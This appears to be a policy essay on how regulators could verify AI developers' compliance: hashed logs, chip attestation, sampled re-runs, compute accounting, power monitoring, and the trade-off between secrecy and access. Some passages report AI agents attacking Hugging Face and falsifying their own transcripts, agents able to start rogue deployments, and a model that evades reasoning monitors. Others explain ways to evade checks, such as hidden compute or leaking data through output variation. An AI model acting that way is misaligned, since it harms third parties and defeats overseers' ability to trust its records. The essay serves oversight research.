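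Nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that independent experts can validate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Their example is two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring their neutrons. No similar measurement distinguishes an experiment chosen by an AI system from the same experiment chosen by a person, since both may use the same code and chips.

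Nobody has a template for banned AI research. Inspectors can use a warhead from a missile base as a template because it is almost certainly genuine, but they have no equivalent source for an agreed example of AI-automated AI research. Legislators therefore have to define it, and an information barrier can check research against that definition only if it is precise enough to turn into a program.

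Another difference is that a warhead inspector confirms that a declared object is present, whereas an AI regulator wants to confirm that undeclared research is absent. In the 2009 exercise, inspectors searched the empty rooms with radiation detectors before and after the dismantling to check that nobody had hidden material there. A regulator would similarly need to look for experiments missing from the records, for example by using evidence from the chips, which the next section covers.

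Information barriers can also take a long time to develop. Britain and Norway worked on one for eight years, but the properties of plutonium stayed the same during that time. A frontier developer may replace its launch software several times a year, and both sides would have to recheck the barrier each time.

In some ways, though, the AI problem is easier. A program can check every launch record exactly, without the random variation of neutron counts. A developer can also legally let a reviewer read its secrets, while a nuclear-armed state can't legally show a warhead's design to an inspector from a country without such weapons. An AI barrier can therefore be used as a first check for whether human review is needed, and doesn't have to give the final answer by itself.

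Neither kind of inspection can offer certainty. Persbo and Bjorningstad call absolute confirmation that a warhead is authentic "a fool's errand", because inspectors would have to open the weapon to get it.

### What the history of nuclear inspections suggests

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how well countries had detected violations of three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures, though some violations may remain undiscovered.

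The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite being inspected, and this persuaded governments to strengthen the inspections. An AI regulator that checked only declared experiments would risk missing secret ones too.

Baker thought concerns about AI secrets would be manageable if researchers developed secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the work on them, because countries had already agreed to reveal the locations of nuclear sites and let inspectors near sensitive equipment. He considered only AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. The successes he described came largely from declarations, satellites, sensors and fairly simple on-site measurements, so they are not evidence that information barriers work. Some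 of the agreements have since lapsed, including New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, which expired in February 2026.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) later set out a much more detailed plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The plan separates checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing, and includes six largely independent ways to do both. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and the team expects that developers or governments could probably get around these until research makes substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Their effectiveness is uncertain, but they need less preparation, and an engineer who has worked on an unrecorded experiment can report it even when the information barrier shows a green light.

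## Proving how compute was used without revealing the work

An experiment that is missing from a developer's records still occupies chips and uses electricity. A regulator could therefore look for it by comparing what the chips did with what the developer declared. Researchers have proposed ways to do this without showing the regulator the work itself. Together they form a chain of four steps:

1. The developer sends the regulator a short code that fixes the contents of its records.
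2. The chips sign statements about the software they ran.
3. The regulator picks random pieces of the declared work, and a computer that both sides trust runs them again.
4. Only the verdict leaves that computer.

Companies can already buy the technology for some of these steps, while others exist only as designs.

### Fixing the records with a hash

The short code is a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone edits the file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to an unknown file.

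Suppose a developer hashes its experiment log every night and sends the regulator the resulting 64-character code. An inspector who reads the log six months later can hash it again and compare the two codes. The codes won't match if somebody has since changed the time of an approval from 09:30 to 03:15.

Short, predictable records need extra protection. If a record contained only the word "approved" or "refused", anyone could hash both words and see which code matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

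If a developer made a single hash of the whole log, it would have to reveal the whole log to prove one record. The developer can instead hash each record separately, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash remains. To check one record out of a million, an inspector needs only that record and about 20 other hashes, so the developer can keep the rest of the log private.

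The developer has to send the log's hash before it knows which records the regulator will check, or it could correct those records first. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the log hasn't changed since the hash was made, and the log could have been false when the developer wrote it.

### Getting the chips to sign

Attestation is a signed statement, made by hardware or software, about what a computer ran. A private key inside the computer's chip produces the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The chip's owner should not be able to read the private key.

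Secure boot lets the chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. In remote attestation, the regulator's computer then sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip hashes the software it is running, adds the random number and signs the result. The regulator compares the hash with that of the approved version. The random number stops the developer from replaying a response the chip signed earlier, when it was running approved software.

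Confidential computing keeps the work secret while it runs. The hardware encrypts and isolates the data so that other software on the machine, and even the machine's operator, can't read or change it. Baker and colleagues explain how two parties that distrust each other could each supply encrypted data that only an agreed program on particular hardware can open. The program then returns a signed result. A regulator could run secret test questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

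Google Cloud already supports confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential computing reduced the rate at which Nvidia's newer B200 chips ran a language model by about 1–3% when the software was set up well, and by 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be useful. For a developer with 100,000 chips, even a 3% loss is equivalent to losing the use of 3,000 of them.

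Those tests used one machine, whereas frontier training uses thousands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips. The technology has advanced since then, because the B200 tests included encrypted traffic between chips, but producing a signed account of an entire frontier training run is much harder.

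Baker and colleagues call such an account a workload certificate. It might state that particular code and data produced a particular model, or that a particular model wrote a given text. A limited version is available as open-source software. The developer could still hide a certificate it didn't like. To prevent this, each chip could count the certificates it issues and keep the count in storage that the developer can't edit. If a chip has issued 52 and the regulator has received 51, the regulator knows one is missing.

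Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware, so a chip's signature is better evidence against an ordinary company than against a determined state.

Most research in this field assumes that a government may try to deceive inspectors. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider a government that might enlist the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the AI developer in the same deception. A national regulator inspecting a company has an easier job, because it can usually rely on an independent chip maker and can punish a supplier that lies. Google is an exception because it designs its own AI chips.

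### Running a sample again

A signature can show which program ran, but the program may not match its label. Rerunning part of the work is a more direct test, and it also works on chips that can't produce signatures.

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model (checkpoints). It commits to hashes of the checkpoints, code and data. The regulator then picks a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints. A separate set of computers starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the declared training and tests whether the result is close to the later one.

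Both sides have to trust those computers. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the regulator supplies and operates the machines so that it can trust the results. The developer controls the room that houses them, where it blocks stray cables and radio signals, checks that people don't carry out storage devices, and allows only an agreed answer to leave.

The regulator doesn't need to repeat everything. If a fraction f of the segments violates the rule, and each check recognises a violation when it meets one, the chance that n random checks find at least one violation is

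detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments contain violations, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. In general, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of segments with violations. If that fraction is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 checks.

The number of segments an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the total. With 100 million agent transcripts a week, an inspector could read 300 at random and have the same 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of them. But 1% of 100 million is a million transcripts. If agents broke the rule in only 10,000, the inspector would need to check about 30,000 for that chance, and would probably have to use software for most of the reading.

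The chance of catching a violation depends as much on how reliably each check detects a bad segment as on how many segments are checked. If each check detects a bad segment only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of segments. A larger sample doesn't help if the test can't detect the violation at all.

Developers could try to fool the re-run. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that only copies in model weights the developer calculated elsewhere. A developer could also join records from separate runs and present them as one. Requiring the developer to use the training data in a random order it didn't choose prevents many of these tricks. That defence doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as happens in much reinforcement learning.

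Honestly reported calculations can also give different results when rerun, because tiny rounding differences between chips or settings add up. A regulator that allows for those differences leaves some room for cheating. This problem may be shrinking. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

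### Adding up the work

Re-running a sample tests the work that a developer declared. Compute accounting, which compares that declared work with what the chips could have done, looks for the rest:

unexplained work = (chips × peak speed × time × utilisation) − verified declared work

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the part in brackets to calculate how much computing a cloud company has provided to each customer. It would take the figures from allocation logs and billing records.

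Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is about 2.59 million seconds, so the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the regulator has verified 9.5 × 10²⁵ of these, about 8.7 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained. That is 8% of the total, or the month's work of roughly 8,400 of the chips.

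The remainder is less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the American state laws start to apply, so the developer can't have hidden a training run of that size on these chips during the month. But it is enough for about 870 experiments of 10²² operations each. Compute accounting therefore works much better for enforcing a limit on large training runs than a rule about who approves small experiments.

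Even this result depends on knowing the utilisation accurately. Each percentage point represents 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 37% utilisation the remainder almost disappears, and at 45% it more than doubles to 2.2 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A developer with something to hide would claim that its chips had spent a lot of time waiting for data, and an honest developer with inefficient software might say the same.

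A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's older A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit format. A developer that declares work in the 16-bit format could use any spare time to run hidden work in the 8-bit format, performing twice as many operations as the declared format would allow in that time.

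### Measuring the electricity

A power meter provides evidence that doesn't pass through the developer's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work such a meter could fail to rule out. They express the results as fractions of the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

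In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. This is possible because a developer can run its declared work with unusually little energy and use the saved electricity for hidden work in a faster format. The worst case combines assumptions that may be impossible for any real schedule to meet at once. But a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 of declared capacity.

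The fraction fell to 0.059 when the regulator had the most additional help, such as the ability to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions. If that figure applied to the 100,000 chips in the example, it would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the unexplained remainder. The meter couldn't show whether the remainder was hidden work or idle time.

The pattern of the current over time may reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the current patterns while the chip ran a language model or sat idle, the two permitted activities, and then had a program flag anything that looked different. The program detected all 188 bursts of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes and occurred between periods of permitted activity.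 Its median delay was three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This could be useful against a developer that claims to be serving customers while it trains a new model. But the experiment used a single chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise to fool the program. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the regulator would get over 11,000 an hour.

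The reference recording is the weak point. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 samples of training to them, the program stopped detecting one type of disguised training, without any warning. A regulator would have to supervise the recording closely. The method also seems a poor fit for a research cluster, where the permitted work includes training and a hidden experiment may look like all the others.

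### Three designs and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues' six-layer framework, introduced in the previous section, offers a set of options. Its three technical layers use security features on the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The security features could give the most precise results, but existing chips may not be secure enough, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and some cable taps could be added to existing data centres, though precise accounting might require a sensor for every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

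Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would place a second processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anybody tampers with it. This processor can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip. These processors could combine their records and sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a chip that lacks a valid licence. A regulator that only wants evidence doesn't need that power, and developers would have good reason to worry about who controlled it.

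Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is the most recent of the three designs. It sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and hashes everything that passes through. The regulator receives only the hashes. It can later pick some of them and require the developer to provide the original data in a secure facility, where a computer checks whether the declared work produced that data.

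The developer and the regulator don't have to trust the same processor. A simple optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the developer its own copy of the signal, so it can confirm that the regulator receives only hashes.

The gateway must also stop the developer from smuggling out data in parts of internet messages that can normally hold any value. It overwrites those parts with random numbers. Each side contributes to every number and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The gateway then sends the messages on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a hidden signal.

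So far the team has run a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Existing equipment performs some of the same functions at full speed, but nobody has tested the complete gateway in hardware. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, with the parts costing less than the labour.

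| | Six-layer framework | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Traffic gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it collects evidence | Chips, cables and power supplies, as well as staff and intelligence | Beside each AI chip, in a sealed enclosure | Cables into and out of the data centre |
| What both sides must trust | Depends on the layer; re-running work needs jointly secured computers | The second processor and its enclosure | No single processor, but the building must have no other way out for data |
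| Stated readiness | Interviews and whistleblowing could start soon; developers could probably evade the technical layers without much more research | Feasible in some form, with compromises in early versions | A design and a slow simulation |
| Main gap for AI research | Small experiments may fall within its margin of error | Chips without the device | Hidden work whose results stay inside |

The last gap is serious for AI-automated research. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to stop a developer from taking the results of hidden work out of a data centre. A research agent doesn't need to take results out, because it can use them to plan its next experiment inside the data centre.

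Some results could still leak. A language model's replies vary slightly for innocent reasons, and a developer could use that variation to carry a hidden message. At about 0.1 bits for each token (a word or part of one), a busy cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and making the calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak rate.

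### Proofs that need no trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a jointly trusted computer. The developer commits to its data and model, then computes a proof that the regulator can check without seeing either.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes what existing systems can prove. Some show that a committed model produced a particular output. Others show that each step of training used the committed data and weights. Still others prove one property of the training, for example that the developer followed a privacy method correctly.

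Proofs about training are the most relevant here, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls them substantially harder than proofs about a model's output, because training takes far longer and often involves randomness. As a shortcut, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model achieves a stated score on public text, instead of proving every training step. This prevents the developer from substituting another model or exaggerating the score. But the proof doesn't show how the developer reached that score, so either an AI-run or a human-run research programme could produce it.

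A proof about approvals might be more practical. Checking that each of 3,000 launches follows a signed approval takes very little computation compared with training a model, so existing methods should be able to handle it. The regulator would learn that the committed log followed the rule, but nothing about the experiments. This would do the same job as the sealed computer in the previous section, without equipment that either side could tamper with. As with the sealed computer, the developer could still leave a launch out of the log.

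### Chips that nobody declared

These methods only cover chips that the regulator knows about. A developer could pass every check at its declared data centres while still running forbidden research on a rented cluster abroad. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational developer will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so a regulator gains little from perfecting its checks on known chips if it ignores unknown ones.

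*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer can spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without any new technology. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the companies would need to share information to detect this.

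Small research projects would still be hard to find. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. An experiment on 50 undeclared chips would probably be discovered only if someone disclosed it.

### What the chips can't show

An experiment may use the same code and chips whether a person or an AI system chose it, so a signed certificate for the experiment can't show which of them chose it.

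Attesting to the AI agent's own work would help somewhat. A chip could sign a statement that a particular model wrote a settings file at 03:14. If an experiment with exactly those settings started at 03:20, and no person had signed an approval in between, the regulator would have strong evidence that AI had proposed and launched it.

A developer could easily break that connection, because changing a single character changes the file's hash, and an engineer could type the agent's suggestion into a new file. A manager's signature also doesn't prove that the manager read the proposal, so an inspector would still need the transcripts and interviews described earlier.

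The table below gives a rough judgement of what a developer could prove to a national regulator in December 2026, assuming the regulator trusts the chip maker.

| Claim | Can the developer attest to it today? |
|---|---|
| "We haven't changed this approval log since 1 November." | Yes, with a hash that the regulator received on that date |
| "This approved program ran on this machine." | Yes, on chips that support confidential computing |
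| "Our launch software refuses experiments without a signed approval." | Partly; a machine can prove that it runs the software, but not that staff have no other way to launch experiments |
| "We didn't use the new model for research before day 14." | Partly; chips could sign which models they ran, but every chip would have to take part, and a slightly altered copy of the model would have a different hash |
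| "We used no more than 10²⁶ operations this month." | Roughly, for declared chips, with a margin that could hide many small experiments |
| "We did no other AI research anywhere." | No |
| "A person understood and chose each experiment." | No |

Nightly hashes of the launch log, approval log and agent transcripts are probably the cheapest and most useful place to start. A regulator could require them now, before the more ambitious hardware is ready.

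## Whether secrecy justifies weaker detection

A nightly hash can show that nobody has edited a log, but a regulator learns nothing from the log until somebody reads it. Developers cite secrecy as a reason to limit who reads such logs and what readers may publish. METR's reports offer the best evidence of how much those limits weaken detection, because METR describes its access and comments on redactions.

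### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public facts METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

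METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it highly robust. It said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. The companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant. It also objected to relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to the assessment. METR acknowledges that it made these choices partly to keep good relations with the companies, but it stands by its findings.

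METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers can't rule out that a fifth company did so.

Lucas Sato of METR likewise said that redactions had not affected the conclusions of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. He listed the redacted material as details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report.

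A report can also be hard to check even when nothing in it is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section of its February risk report. But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

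Anthropic expressed more confidence in the public version of a later report than in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

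Redactions therefore seem to have done little harm to METR's own conclusions, since it could usually read the original. They harm the public more, because nobody else can check whether METR was right.

### Missing transcripts at OpenAI

Missing records can mislead a reviewer more than redactions do, because the reviewer may not know anything is missing. Missing records nearly misled METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days.

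| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

After the first visit, METR told OpenAI it couldn't draw confident conclusions. It proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without the broader set, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything METR had asked for.

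METR then tested how complete its transcripts were. It had a copy of the messages the agents had written to each other on a shared message board. It searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 of the messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, also found that most of the activity was missing, and collected the larger set.

From the extra transcripts, METR could work out how the agents' joint projects had developed, and it learned that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. Its report would have missed this if METR had published after the second visit.

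It isn't clear how far secrecy was to blame. OpenAI's stated reason was time, and its staff were still investigating the attack themselves. But *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's vice president for research and safety wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher on the collaboration, says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

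Secrecy limited what METR could publish. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as how often the agents' workspaces had reset. METR said it didn't think the redacted details of the resets were material to understanding the incident.

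The agreed scope was narrow too. METR had seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added, and it could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation into the attack. It also couldn't run the internal model most involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR believes a thorough inquiry needs complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* went further and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

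A regulator could copy METR's completeness test by picking random entries from one set of records, such as messages between agents, and checking whether the developer had supplied the matching transcripts.

### The dispute over architectures

In its spring assessment, METR judged that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the four companies had told it about their models' architectures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it crucial that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Anthropic now withholds this kind of information about architecture from its embedded evaluators.

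If Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of a model's reasoning and didn't tell METR, METR might keep relying on transcripts that had become much less useful.

Concern about such designs grew on 1 September, when The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) calls the reported technique "recurrent depth", a form of the design described earlier, which feeds a model's internal numbers back into itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" and said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

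OpenAI researchers have since published a comparison of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. They found that newer models could more often solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. According to Inc. Russia, they named architecture as one cause, along with training methods and the wish to save computing. They cautioned that a model's ability to alter its written reasoning doesn't prove that it intends to deceive.

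This affects the developer's own safeguards as well as outside inspection, because its monitors rely partly on the same written reasoning, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. So a model better suited to automating AI research may also be harder to monitor while it does so.

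The safety argument for keeping such a design secret is serious, because rivals might copy it. Pachocki worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. This is a good reason not to publish the design, but a weak one for hiding it from a regulator that must judge whether transcripts are still reliable evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worked on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' reasoning.

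OpenAI was looking for the source of The Information's story, and Balesni says the company's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of passing on the secret. Greenblatt was one of the three outside researchers on the Hugging Face inquiry and had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He denies leaking any confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

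The company's security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls disappearing messages an ordinary security practice, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he sent. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove this access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

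But OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal wasn't the only reason. The Associated Press (2026) reported a company statement that cited a "breach of trust", and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes OpenAI as citing a "pattern of misconduct". The company hasn't publicly described the misconduct in detail.

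Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three leaked the design, or that OpenAI used a security investigation as a pretext to remove critics. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release for legal or privacy reasons. It also had cause to worry about leaks, since prosecutors had recently accused a former engineer of bugging its conference room.

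The dismissals could make detection harder even if OpenAI was right. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An inspector who wants to know whether managers read the proposals they approve needs employees who will talk. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, but thezvi notes that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it.

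### The case for withholding

A developer can make a good case for secrecy on safety grounds, because a leak can speed up every developer that obtains the secret, including those that no regulator can inspect.

A national lead can also leave time for caution. Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead of foreign rivals, and its government makes them wait 90 days before using new models for research. They would still be ahead after the wait. But if a leak gave the rivals a method worth five months of progress, the same wait would put the country's developers behind, and the government would come under pressure to drop it.

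Leaked descriptions of safeguards could help attackers immediately. A regulator that collects too little evidence can ask for more the next year, but it cannot undo a leak.

These are strong arguments against publication and large archives. They're weaker against letting a small team read selected records at the developer's office, because little of the material leaves the building.

### The case for access

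The developer decides what to call secret, but other people may suffer most of the harm if it hides a violation. When deciding how much evidence to release, the developer will naturally count its own losses from a leak in full, but may give much less weight to an accident that would mainly hurt the public.

A company also gains from overclaiming, which means marking harmless or merely embarrassing material as secret. Suppose ten pages of a 100-page file contain real secrets. If the company marks all 100, its lawyers don't have to sort them, it avoids awkward questions, and it usually suffers no downside.

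There is little evidence that developers overclaim secrecy. METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions reasonable. METR's accounts of other redactions contain no example of one that hid a violation. But a company has less reason to overclaim when it knows an independent reader will see the original, so this record may not predict what companies do when nobody can check.

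Honest claims of secrecy can still obstruct a review, because the same information may be valuable and relevant to a model's risks. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a contract, an evaluator who finds that a new architecture has made monitoring unreliable might need permission to publish the reason.

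A regulator could discourage developers from claiming too much secrecy by requiring a reason for each redacted passage, having an independent reader check a random sample, and fining developers for plainly false claims. If a developer refused to show a record even in confidence, the regulator could assume that the record was unfavourable, as courts sometimes do when a party withholds evidence.

Confidential access greatly weakens the argument that secrecy must limit detection. Anthropic relies on this point in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which explains that the company gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access is essential because tests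 of a finished model could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in its development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### A break-even rule

The two sides are weighing the same few quantities, which a simple rule can bring together. A developer should disclose a set of records to a regulator if

added detection × chance of a violation × harm averted > added leak risk × loss from a leak

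Added detection is how much the records raise the chance of catching a violation that has happened. Harm averted is the damage the regulator prevents by catching the violation. All figures should cover the same period, such as a year.

Suppose the records raise the detection probability by 0.3, the chance of a violation is 0.05, and disclosure adds 0.04 to the risk of a leak, roughly the figure from the earlier example with three new holders. These values are invented. The rule then gives

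0.3 × 0.05 × harm averted > 0.04 × loss from a leak

so the harm averted must be more than about 2.7 times the loss. If a leak would cost $100 million, disclosure is worthwhile when catching a violation would prevent more than about $270 million of damage.

The result depends heavily on the chance of a violation, which nobody knows. If that chance were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the harm would have to be more than 13 times the loss. A regulator should therefore ask for more from a developer whose figures already look suspicious.

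The rule also leaves out deterrence. Suppose the regulator would catch 20% of violations without the records and 50% with them, and that the greater risk of being caught reduces the chance of a violation from 5% to 3%. The chance of an undetected violation then falls from 4% to 1.5%, whereas without deterrence it would fall only to 2.5%. The harm then has to be only 1.6 times the loss.

### The answer for each kind of evidence

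A regulator should apply the rule to each kind of evidence separately. The table below does this for the five levels of detail described earlier, under a law that requires human approval of experiments. It keeps the 5% chance of a violation and the four-point increase in leak risk. The other inputs are again invented.

| Evidence added | Added detection | Loss if it leaks | Harm averted must exceed |
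|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figures | 0.10 | $5 million | $40 million |
| Approval records | 0.30 | $10 million | $27 million |
| Agent transcripts | 0.20 | $100 million | $400 million |
| Source code and settings | 0.05 | $200 million | $3.2 billion |
| Full training recipe | 0.01 | $500 million | $40 billion |

If catching a violation would avert $1 billion of harm, the regulator should see the first three kinds of evidence but not the last two. Judging all five as one package would wrongly favor disclosing them all. Together they raise the probability of detection by 0.66 and put $815 million at risk, so the package breaks even at about $990 million of averted harm, just under the $1 billion assumed here. The approval records and transcripts provide most of the benefit, while the code and recipe create most of the risk.

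Where inspectors read the transcripts also matters. If reading them at the developer's office adds only one percentage point to the leak risk instead of four, the break-even harm falls from $400 million to $100 million.

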